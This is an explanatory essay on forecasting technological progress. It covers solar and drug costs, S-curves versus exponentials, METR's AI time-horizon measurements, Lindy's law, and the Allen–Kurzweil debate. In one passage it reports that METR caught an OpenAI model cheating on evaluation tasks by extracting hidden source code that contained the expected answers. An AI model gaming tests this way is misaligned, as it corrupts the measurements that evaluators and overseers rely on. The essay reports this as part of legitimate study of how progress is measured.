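The sample is also a poor guide to computing, because 39 of the 53 technologies are chemicals or metals and only four are hardware. Much of the chemical data comes from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so those records stop just before the 1973 oil crisis raised the industry's costs. On the other hand, the data are crude, and Farmer and Lafond expect that cleaner data would make the forecasts more accurate. For example, the price per television set does not reflect how much better the sets became over the period.

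### Grading old forecasts

Old lists of predictions include the failures that price databases leave out. The best-known list is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener. It names one hundred technical innovations "very likely" to arrive by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to rate each prediction on a scale from remarkable success to plain mistake. They judged about 45 percent of the predictions accurate. Andy Hines, who teaches forecasting at the University of Houston, graded the list himself and found that 49 percent had clearly happened and another 25 percent had come close.

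About 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with 50 percent or less in each of the eight other fields, which included aerospace, materials and health. The highest-rated predictions included "pervasive business use of computers" and satellite broadcasts to homes, while the lowest-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. The economist John Kay similarly argues that someone in 1966 who projected the past pace of change would have expected too much in transport, materials and medicines, and too little only in electronics.

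This is good evidence that computing was easier to predict, but not that its forecasters could give precise dates. Splitting a hundred items among nine fields leaves only about a dozen in each, and "pervasive business use of computers" is a much easier prediction to meet than a target speed or price. Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident in the list as a whole. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) concludes from their wording that they expected 90 to 95 percent of the items to come true.

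*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) graded 435 forecasts from 16 documents, all made at least ten years ahead. A forecast succeeded if the event happened on the predicted date, give or take 30 percent of the forecasting period. Technology forecasts succeeded 37 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for population forecasts and 18 percent for economic ones. Among methods, extrapolation of quantitative trends succeeded most often, at 48 percent, followed by qualitative trend analysis at 41 percent and models at 38 percent. Expert judgment succeeded 16 percent of the time.

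The gap between trends and experts is less clear than it looks. All but one of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND study, and half of the successful quantitative forecasts came from one NASA report. Without that report, the success rate for quantitative trends drops to 37 percent, about the same as for models. Still, other studies support the gap. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine possible influences on accuracy and found that only the method and the time horizon had a significant effect. Quantitative methods and shorter horizons did better. Mullins found no effect of horizon, but every forecast in that study was long-range, and a 30-year forecast could miss by nine years and still count as a success.

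*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) checked predictions Americans made over those fifty years and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to coming true. Here too, specialists did no better in their own subject than other people. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly worse than predictions about the technology itself, so predictions of how cheaper chips will change society call for more caution than predictions about the chips.

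More recent tests suggest that extrapolating trends is more accurate than relying on expert forecasts, but they do not show which formula is best. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, searched 5,498 records and found only 25 studies that described their methods fully and tested them on data held back from the forecaster. Many of these studies introduce a new method and report that it beats older ones, sometimes on only four data points, so it is hard to know which of these results would generalize. In the review's most useful comparison, Meng and colleagues looked at six energy technologies. Forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws were closer to the actual costs than the experts' forecasts were, but every method underestimated progress.

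### Better tools, more expensive drugs

Drug development became less efficient while computing improved. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated how many new drugs American regulators had approved for each billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. The number had halved about every nine years since 1950, an 80-fold fall in all. They named the trend Eroom's law, which is Moore's law spelled backward.

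The tools of drug research improved greatly during those years. Chemists learned to make hundreds of times as many candidate molecules, and machines tested them far faster. In Farmer and Lafond's data, DNA sequencing fell in price even faster than transistors. Somebody who extrapolated those trends to the cost of a medicine would have predicted a fall, but the cost rose.

Scannell and colleagues suggested several causes. A new drug has to improve on the old ones, which still work and become cheap once their patents expire, so each success makes the next one harder. Regulators add requirements after safety failures and rarely remove them. Companies also moved toward testing huge numbers of molecules against a single target in the laboratory, which may predict effects in patients less well than the slower methods it replaced. In a later model by Scannell and Jim Bosley, a slightly less predictive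 laboratory test can cancel out the benefit of testing ten or even a hundred times as many molecules.

Eroom's law did not last either. Drug approvals per dollar stopped falling around 2010 and then recovered somewhat, so a pessimist who extended the trend would also have been wrong. The trend in sequencing costs covers only one step in making a drug, and making that step almost free can't make the whole process cheap if the expensive part is a clinical trial lasting several years.

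### Kurzweil's solar forecast

In a 2008 op-ed in The Christian Science Monitor, Kurzweil predicted that the "tipping point" at which solar power would cost less than fossil fuels was "only a few years away". He also wrote that solar generation was doubling every two years and, at that rate, could meet all of the world's energy needs within 20 years.

He was right about the direction of costs, but his date was too early. In 2014 a developer offered to sell solar power in Dubai for 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, close to the 5 cents that Nagy and colleagues gave for electricity from coal. Worldwide, the average new solar farm became cheaper than the average new fossil-fuel plant only toward the end of the decade, about ten years after the op-ed, and that excludes the cost of storing power for the night. By 2020 power from new solar farms cost about 6 cents on average. Nagy and colleagues had forecast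 6 cents for home systems. Their rule of thumb was that large plants cost two-thirds as much as home systems, so 6 cents for a solar farm corresponds to about 9 cents for a home system. That is higher than their central forecast but within their range.

Kurzweil expected nanotechnology to bring about the change in solar power, and he classed it as an information technology whose capability doubles about every year. Solar module prices had been halving about every seven years. They fell faster after 2008, mostly because manufacturers, largely in China, got much better at mass-producing ordinary silicon panels.

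The conclusion of the growth forecast was wrong even though the trend held. The world generated about 12 terawatt-hours of solar electricity in 2008 and about 2,100 in 2024. That is seven and a half doublings in 16 years, or one every 2.1 years, almost exactly the rate he gave. But the world was already using about 140,000 terawatt-hours of energy a year in 2008. Ten doublings by 2028 would bring solar to only about 12,000, less than a tenth of that. Meeting all of it would have taken between 13 and 14 doublings, or about 27 years at his rate.

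The claim fails even on a more generous count. Electric motors and heat pumps waste much less energy than engines and boilers, so an all-electric world might need only a third as much, but 12,000 terawatt-hours would still cover only about a quarter of that. In 2024 solar supplied about 7 percent of the world's electricity and a much smaller share of its total energy.

Farmer and Lafond made a similar mistake in passing when they extrapolated solar's growth and suggested that it could supply 20 percent of the world's energy consumption by 2027. In 2024 it supplied about 2 percent, so generation would have to grow tenfold in three years. Official forecasters, by contrast, repeatedly expected too little solar. Extrapolating solar's price worked much better than extrapolating the amount built, which also depends on land, power lines and how quickly people replace cars and furnaces.

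### Why some costs fall faster

Since 1956, the inflation-adjusted price of solar modules has fallen by a factor of more than 2,000. Over roughly the same period, the cost of American nuclear electricity doubled or tripled. Coal cost about the same in the early 2010s as it had in 1890.

One explanation is the size of the product. A factory makes millions of nearly identical solar cells, so engineers can try a change and measure the result within days or weeks. A nuclear plant takes years to build, each site needs its own adjustments, and a company may finish only a few plants during an engineer's career. Chips resemble solar cells in this respect, because the billions of transistors in a processor come in a small number of designs that the factory prints repeatedly.

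Another explanation is how tightly the parts depend on each other. James McNerney, Farmer and colleagues worked this out in a simple mathematical model in 2011. Engineers pick a part, redesign it along with every part that has to change with it, and keep the new version if it is cheaper. As the design improves, fewer random changes make it better. If each part stands alone, halving the cost makes the next improvement half as likely. If three parts have to change together, it makes the next improvement an eighth as likely (½ × ½ × ½). With d parts in each cluster, cost falls in proportion to:

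(number of attempts)^(−1/d)

Doubling the number of attempts therefore cuts the cost by 50 percent when each part can be changed on its own, by 21 percent when parts must be changed three at a time, and by only 7 percent when they must be changed ten at a time. If attempts rise with production, costs follow Wright's law, and simpler designs improve faster. The model may also explain why drugs are difficult, since a molecule that fixes one process in the body usually affects many others.

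Raw material prices limit how far some costs can fall. Fuel makes up about 40 percent of the cost of electricity from coal, and its price has no long-run downward trend. Coal plants turn about a third of the fuel's energy into electricity. Farmer and Lafond calculate that raising this to two-thirds, an extraordinary improvement, would only halve the fuel needed. Solar modules make that much progress in about seven and a half years. Sunlight is free, and nearly all of a solar module's cost is manufacturing, which engineers can keep improving.

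These explanations fit solar, chips and nuclear power well, partly because researchers developed them with those cases in mind. Other technologies fit less well. Concentrating solar plants use mirrors to heat a fluid and drive a turbine, and builders assemble each plant on site. Their costs still fell by about 7 percent a year in Farmer and Lafond's data, not far behind the 10 percent for factory-made panels. Geothermal plants, which require drilling wells into rock that differs at every site, had one of the steadiest trends.

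## Can anyone tell in advance when an exponential will level off?

Forecasters can sometimes tell in advance when an exponential will level off if they know what will stop the growth. Past growth alone is little help, because an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential until it nears its halfway point. Official forecasters of solar power and birth rates have repeatedly expected a leveling off that did not come. In 2026 three researchers suggested a leveling off for AI, but newer models soon passed the suggested plateau.

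### Two curves that start the same

The standard S-curve is the logistic function:

h(t) = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate, and t₀ is the inflection point, when growth begins to slow. Long before t₀, the term containing e is so large that the 1 beside it makes no difference, and the formula reduces to L × e^(k(t − t₀)), an ordinary exponential. At t₀ the term containing e equals 1, so the S-curve has reached L/2 while the exponential has reached L, only twice as high.

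The table follows three quantities that start at 1 and at first double every period.

| Periods elapsed | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 100,000 | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 64 | 64 | 60 |
| 8 | 256 | 255 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,014 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 3,935 | 804 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 24,681 | 970 |

After six periods, the two S-curves are still within about 6 percent of each other, even though one has a ceiling a hundred times higher.

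Estimating a ceiling from data is just as hard. Suppose three readings taken at equal intervals are 10, 20 and 40, which fit a plain exponential with no ceiling. If the last reading is 39 instead, the S-curve through the three points has a ceiling of 400. A reading of 38 gives a ceiling of 200, and 36 gives 100. A 10 percent error in the last reading can therefore make unlimited growth look like growth that has already reached more than a third of its ceiling.

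The doubling time is a better sign of levelling off. On a logistic S-curve, the growth rate is k × (1 − h ÷ L), where k is the starting rate, h is the current level and L is the ceiling. The rate is 10 percent below its starting value a tenth of the way to the ceiling and 50 percent below it at the halfway point, and the doubling time lengthens as the rate falls. If the doubling time isn't getting longer, either the ceiling is still far off or a new source of growth has replaced the old one.

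### METR's time horizon

In AI, the argument is mostly about one chart, from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Ordinary benchmarks can't settle the argument because their scores level off at 100 percent, however fast AI is improving. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, researchers then write a harder test, and nobody can compare its scores with the old ones. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, instead rates each task by how long it takes a person, which puts easy and hard tests on one scale with no upper limit.

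The result is a time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group posts its measurements, describes the method:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times (an average of their logarithms). Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
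2. An AI model attempts each task six times, and a program scores the attempts.
3. METR fits a curve to the results: chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β), where t is the human time for the task and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
4. When t equals h the chance is exactly one half, so h is the model's 50 percent time horizon.
5. METR plots the logarithm of h against each leading model's release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

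For example, a model with a two-hour horizon and a β of 1 succeeds on half of two-hour tasks, 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks. The curve in step 3 is also logistic, but it describes how one model's success rate falls as tasks get longer and has no bearing on whether progress over the years will level off.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person about two hours, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster. Its chance of success varies among tasks of that length. OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours on METR's original tasks, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, and Naam argues from company data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real work are far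 shorter.

### From 30 seconds to a work week

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the horizons of leading models up to February 2026. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) gives the figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from a November update.

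| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | about 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a work week |

That is about twelve doublings in less than five years. METR's first estimate, covering 2019 to early 2025, was one doubling every seven months. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, with a 95 percent interval of 107 to 161 days. For models released since 2024, the doubling time was 89 days on the new set and 109 days on the old one. Faisal puts the latest doubling time at 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

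The doubling time has therefore shortened since the early years, whereas an S-curve nearing its inflection point would have lengthened it. The difference between 89 and 110 days is too small to read as a slowdown, given that METR changed its tasks between the two estimates. A separate METR study found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

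The horizons of individual models are much less certain than the trend. For Claude Opus 4.6, the interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. The uncertainty is large because there are too few tasks that the best models fail. METR's January set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

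Cheating also makes a model's time horizon harder to measure. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) caught the model cheating, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimated horizon was 11.3 hours if these attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

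In November, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. A systematic error in the human times, of a size the data make plausible, would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which would shift the line on the chart but not change its slope. The slope would change if the bias grew with task length. This could have happened if, for instance, METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data.

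The time-horizon scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Between GPT-4 and o1, leading models crossed the easy range, so some of the rapid growth of 2023 and 2024 was due to the uneven scale. They have since kept up the pace in the harder range, which is evidence against a slowdown in the underlying improvement.

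Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, takes this objection much further. He argues that nobody can call AI progress exponential, or say that it has hit a wall, without a scale on which every unit is the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. AI capability, he says, has no such scale. If he is right, nobody can say whether AI in general is leveling off, only whether a particular measure is. Forecasts about METR's measure are still testable, because anyone can check later what the horizon turned out to be.

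### An S-curve through fifteen models

METR never fitted a logistic curve to its trend with much confidence. It considers a logistic curve a poor fit because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and because small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings when only the early part of the curve is fitted. Its 2025 paper did mention an S-curve, with an inflection point far in the future.

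*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) gives a very different date. The University of Pennsylvania researchers fitted a single S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published, so on their reading growth had already begun to slow.

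Their S-curve also fitted better, with a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The paper gives no unit, but the errors must be measured in minutes, since the best of the 15 models had a horizon of less than three hours. The root-mean-square error is then about 5 minutes for the S-curve and 18 for the exponential.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers scored both curves on the same 15 models used to fit them, and the S-curve has three adjustable numbers to the exponential's two. They also measured the error in raw time. Missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 173 minutes by 10 percent gives a squared error of about 300, while predicting twice GPT-4's horizon of 5.4 minutes gives only 29. A curve fitted this way follows the last few models closely and can miss the early ones by large factors with little effect on its score. METR fitted its exponential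 to logarithms, where predicting double the true horizon counts as the same error for every model, so the comparison used an error measure that only the S-curve had been fitted to minimize.

The measurements were too imprecise to tell the curves apart anyway. METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 81 to 411 minutes, so a difference of a few minutes in average error means little.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call the comparison unfair because the curves minimize different errors, and they accept that testing a curve on the data used to fit it is a key limitation. They describe continued exponential growth as plausible and say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They were right about that fragility, because fifteen noisy measurements could not rule out an S-curve.

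### What later models scored

One can estimate the single S-curve's ceiling from METR's data, because an S-curve is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection point. METR had put OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, at 94 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, released that July, at 109. The halfway point was therefore around 100 minutes, and the ceiling about three and a half hours.

In December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date, METR had already posted a horizon above the ceiling, 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. That result was weak evidence by itself, because its confidence interval extended down to 110 minutes. But METR then measured about 6 hours for GPT-5.2 and 12 for Claude Opus 4.6. Part of the jump comes from METR's new tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent. Raising the ceiling by 55 percent as well would put it at about five and a half hours, less than half of Claude Opus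 4.6's horizon and roughly a seventh of GPT-6 Astra's.

Ge and colleagues had a second, more interesting model, in which progress has two parts. One is the base ability that a model gets from its size and training data. The other is reasoning, which developers have trained into models since late 2024 by rewarding them for working through a problem in writing before they answer. The two multiply:

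horizon = constant × base × (1 + weight × reasoning)

In the researchers' model, base ability and reasoning ability each follow their own S-curve, and reasoning counts only for models trained to do it. The researchers multiply the two because reasoning is useless without a good base model and greatly improves a good one.

When total ability is base ability multiplied by a reasoning factor, growth in one can hide a slowdown in the other. If base ability doubles every year and then stops just as the reasoning factor begins to double every year, the total keeps doubling. It stops only when reasoning levels off too, unless a third source of growth has appeared by then. In the fitted model, base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own on 6 June 2026. The researchers concluded that progress would level off without another breakthrough on the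 scale of reasoning, and left others to judge whether one was coming.

This forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, so only results from later models can distinguish the two. At the second inflection point, reasoning was at half its maximum and base ability was past half, so each could at most double and their product could rise at most fourfold. Continuing METR's original seven-month doubling from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a horizon of around 6 hours at the start of July, which puts the forecast's ceiling at no more than about 24 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a work week, about 40 hours, exceeds that. Astra's result comes from a new set of tasks, but it suggests that this forecast failed, as the simpler curve did.

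*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* also gives some evidence on base ability alone, because it tests models without letting them write out any reasoning ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). From data up to April 2026, the same team had predicted that this time horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September the paper put GPT-6 Astra's at probably 15 to 40 minutes, a rough estimate because the model could already do almost all of the test tasks. If base ability had begun leveling off in late 2024, it should not have exceeded a forecast made in 2026.

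A defender of the two-part model could answer that a breakthrough did arrive. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, wrote in May in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that much of the recent advance probably came from giving models tools such as code interpreters and ways of checking their own work, rather than from making the models bigger. He sees no guarantee that the curves will continue. Perhaps tools were the third source of growth. But if people can name a new breakthrough whenever the line keeps rising, "progress will level off unless there is a breakthrough" hardly forecasts anything. To make it a useful forecast, they would have to list beforehand what would count as a breakthrough.

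### Leveling off too early

In the essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander replies to people who respond to every AI chart by saying that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids (S-curves). He agrees that they do, but objects to the assumption that the curve is always about to level off, and gives three examples of forecasters who made this assumption.

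His first example is United Nations demographers, who kept predicting that steadily falling birth rates were about to fall more slowly. The rates kept falling. South Korea's may have flattened in 2025, but Colombia's and Chile's are still going down. Forecasts of solar power in the *World Energy Outlook*, an annual report by the International Energy Agency, were wrong in the same way. Each edition treated the latest year's growth as a peak or close to one, but installations kept climbing. His third example is the paper by Ge and colleagues. The next model to appear was far above their curve.

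These cases show that experts can be wrong about a slowdown year after year, but not how often that happens, because Alexander looked for slowdowns that forecasters had called too early. Forecasters have also made the opposite mistake, for example with 10-gigahertz processors and the iPod's storage. Alexander is harsher on Ge and colleagues than their paper deserves, since they presented the plateau as one plausible outcome.

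He includes a trend that did level off. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engine, starting with propellers and then turbojets. Each generation improved until it neared its limit and a better one replaced it. Kurzweil's five computing technologies followed one another in the same way, but the series of engines ended at about 3,500 kilometers per hour, when nobody had enough reason to pay for another generation.

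His best point is that growth may stop far above the level at which AI becomes dangerous, so knowing that it must stop eventually shouldn't reassure anyone worried about reaching that level. In the table of S-curves, the one with a ceiling of 100,000 passes 1,000 at almost the same time as the exponential.

### Seven years down, how many to go?

Alexander recommends Lindy's law for a trend that nobody understands. Under this rule of thumb, a process will last about as long again as it already has. He explains it with geysers. If a visitor reads on a sign that a geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is likely. If the sign gives the last eruption as 100,000 years ago, arriving just before the next one would be an amazing coincidence.

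The arithmetic depends on that idea of arriving at a random moment. If somebody comes across a process at random, the fraction of its life that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which made it seven years old. For it to end within two more years, its whole life would have to be shorter than nine years, so more than seven-ninths of it would already be over. The chance of that is 1 − 7/9, or 22 percent. In general:

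chance of ending within x more years = 1 − age ÷ (age + x)

Setting x equal to the age gives 50 percent, so the median forecast is that the process will last as long again as it already has. Alexander also says it will do so "on average", which is a different assumption. Under the formula above, the average remaining life is infinite, because a few extremely long-lived processes dominate it. A version of the rule in which the average remaining life equals the age gives 1 − (7/9)², or 40 percent. Alexander admits that he does not know what his choice of distribution means for AI.

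The starting date matters even more. The table applies the 22 percent formula to other starting dates that somebody could defend.

| What the trend is, and when it began | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computation, Kurzweil's chart (1939) | 87 years | 2% |
| Modern neural networks (2012) | 14 years | 13% |
| GPT-1, by Alexander's dating (2017) | 9 years | 18% |
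| The "scaling era" (2019) | 7 years | 22% |
| METR's faster doubling (start of 2024) | 2.3 years | 46% |
| Reasoning models (September 2024) | 1.7 years | 55% |

Alexander's own wording favors counting from a late date. He writes that the median wait for a trend to change shape should equal the time since it last did so, and METR's line became steeper around 2024. By that standard, the chance of a change within two years was close to one half, double his figure. But the rule doesn't predict the direction of the change, which could be another speedup rather than a slowdown.

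People also probably don't encounter these trends at random times. They argue about a trend once it has become famous, which takes years of growth, or when it seems to be faltering. The forecast also depends on which cases the trend is compared with. We know a ninety-year-old will not live to 180 because we have seen how long other people live, but nobody agrees on which cases to compare AI with.

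The rule has mixed success on trends whose outcome is known. In 2007, iPod storage had been growing for five years, so the rule gave a two in three chance that growth would stop within ten more, and it did. Official airspeed records began in 1906. In 1976, when the current record was set, the rule would have given less than a 3 percent chance that progress would end within two years, but no one has broken the record since. A proper test would need a large set of trends that someone had chosen before knowing how they turned out. The price databases don't provide one, because they leave out technologies that stopped early.

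### When the limit is visible

Alexander offers Lindy's law only as a last resort and would rather understand what is producing the trend. The standard example is an epidemic, in which total infections follow an S-curve. A forecaster who knows how fast the disease spreads, how quickly people recover and how many are still susceptible can estimate where the curve will bend while cases are still doubling. That information comes from outside the case count. He suggests that for airspeed, an engineer could have worked out the top speed of the last engine type, and an economist could have seen that no country would pay for the next.

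Forecasters can tell in advance that growth in spending on AI chips will have to slow, probably within five years, even if investors stay as keen as they are now. If spending repeats its recent 15-fold rise, it will reach $3.6 trillion a year by late 2028, more than a tenth of the American economy. Another 15-fold rise after that would make it larger than the whole American economy.

That gives a rough date for when one input will level off, but not for when AI's abilities will. Cheaper chips and better algorithms could make up for part of the lost growth, and nobody has identified a comparable limit on how much algorithms can improve.

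## Does more computing power make machines more intelligent?

More computing power usually makes machines more capable if a program can use it. The returns shrink quickly, so each equal improvement tends to take ten times as much calculation as the last. The best-known public debate over the pocket-computer argument, in 2011, was mostly about the program, which both sides wrongly expected to come from studying the brain.

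### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, had funded an institute that maps the brain. In October 2011, he and his colleague Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review. It responded to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, which dates the singularity to 2045. The singularity is the point at which ever-smarter machines surpass human abilities and nobody can predict what comes next.

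Their main objection was that faster hardware would also need new software. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015), they considered three ways of getting this software: understanding the brain scientifically, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. They expected none of them to succeed by 2045.

Allen and Greaves argued that understanding would come too slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories to describe it, so each step is harder than the last. Kurzweil expected each step to be easier. A computer has billions of identical transistors, but Allen and Greaves held that evolution had refined every circuit in the brain individually. The economist Arnold Kling, in *The Complexity Brake*, thought the brake also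 applied to cancer and macroeconomics.

Copying a brain would run into the same trouble. In a passage quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they compared it to simulating a bird in flight, which requires knowing how the bird's parts work together as well as having a complete diagram of its anatomy. They also thought AI programs built from scratch were still brittle. The best medical programs contained detailed knowledge of the human body but could not work out that a tightrope walker must have good balance.

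### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2011) replied a week later in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen and Greaves did not seem to have read his book. He had written the book partly to rebut the claim that software was "stuck in the mud".

His evidence on software came from a 2010 report by the American president's science advisers. In 1988, a production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve. By 2003 it took about a minute, a 43-million-fold improvement. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

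The example is real but unrepresentative. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) traced it to a talk by the mathematician Martin Grötschel and judged that it was "very likely" chosen because the speedup was so large. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) surveyed more than a hundred families of algorithms. About half had improved little or not at all, while 30 to 43 percent had improved at least as much as hardware on problems of moderate size. All of these improvements are faster ways of solving problems that people had already defined, whereas Allen and Greaves were worried about a program that nobody knew how to write.

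Kurzweil had a better answer on the brain. He argued that if every circuit were unique, the brain's design would fill hundreds of trillions of bytes, yet it has to fit in the genome, which holds about 800 million bytes. Removing repeated sequences leaves about 50 million, and he assigned roughly half of those to the brain. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he had similarly put the useful information in the genome at 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word. He wrote there that the genome specifies processes that start from random connections and then organize themselves.

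The biologist PZ Myers had already objected to this reasoning in Freethought Blogs' *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010). Myers wrote that Kurzweil had not measured how much scientists knew about the brain or explained how they would reverse-engineer it, and that "exponential" was not a magic word. A short set of instructions can also be very hard to interpret. The genome's instructions work only inside a living cell, so predicting the result also requires understanding the cell's chemistry.

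Modern AI resembles Kurzweil's picture in one respect, because its design is tiny compared with what it learns. The core of a program for training a small language model takes a few hundred lines of code, while GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, contains 175 billion numbers learned from text.

### Trained without a theory of the mind

Allen and Greaves's crucial premise was that nobody could create the software without "a scientifically deep understanding of cognition". Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, contradict it. Developers train them roughly as follows:

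1. They set up a network of simple calculations controlled by billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random.
2. They feed it a passage of text, and the network gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word).
3. An algorithm works out how each parameter contributed to the error and adjusts it slightly.
4. They repeat this over trillions of tokens.

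None of these steps requires a theory of how people think, yet the resulting models handle the tightrope walker example easily. Researchers still can't explain in detail how a finished model arrives at most of its answers.

Kurzweil was also wrong about the route to the software, which he expected to come from brain scans. Within days of the original essay, Cannon's *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011) came closer by arguing that people can model a system without understanding it, though Cannon also had scanning in mind. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* turns the bird comparison against arguments like Allen and Greaves's. Aircraft do not flap their wings as birds do, and engineers got them to fly without first working out which details of a bird's anatomy mattered.

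The rest of Allen and Greaves's case has held up better. Hardware did need new software. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, appeared only in 2017. Without it and other new methods, a modern chip would mostly have run the programs of 2011 faster. The complexity brake is still a fair description of much of brain science, and it resembles the rising cost of new drugs. But it limits AI only if AI depends on that science. AI Impacts also noted in 2015 that Allen and Greaves gave no measure of how fast research was moving or how far it had to go, so slow progress could not show that the goal was out of reach by 2045.

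### What ten times the computing power bought

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) provides the best measurements from outside language models. It compiles decades of records on the computing power used in five fields and how good the results were.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained by computing power | Data points |
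|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 rating points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather, three days ahead | ⅓ °F less error | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33 |

In each field, steady gains took exponentially more computing. By their formula for chess, a program that examines 1,000 positions a second has a rating of about 1,800, the level of a strong club player. At 10,000 positions a second it reaches about 2,050, and at a million it reaches about 2,530, which is grandmaster level. The first 242-point gain takes 9,000 extra positions a second, the next takes 90,000, and the one after that takes 900,000.

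Looking further ahead in chess quickly requires much more computation. If each player has ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead means checking 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means checking a million. Weather models divide the atmosphere into blocks, and doubling the resolution takes about eight times as much calculation. America's weather agency increased its computing power nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. Its average error in forecasting temperatures three days ahead fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017.

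The percentages in the table measure how closely performance tracked computing power, not how much of the improvement computing power caused. Any two things that both rise for decades will track each other closely, whatever the cause. Thompson and colleagues say the figures also include the changes in algorithms that people made to use the extra computing. If the chess percentage were a share of the credit, it would leave only 12 percent for everything other than computing. Yet the paper also cites a test indicating that a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have matched the world champion Garry Kasparov, several years before IBM's Deep Blue did so with far more hardware.

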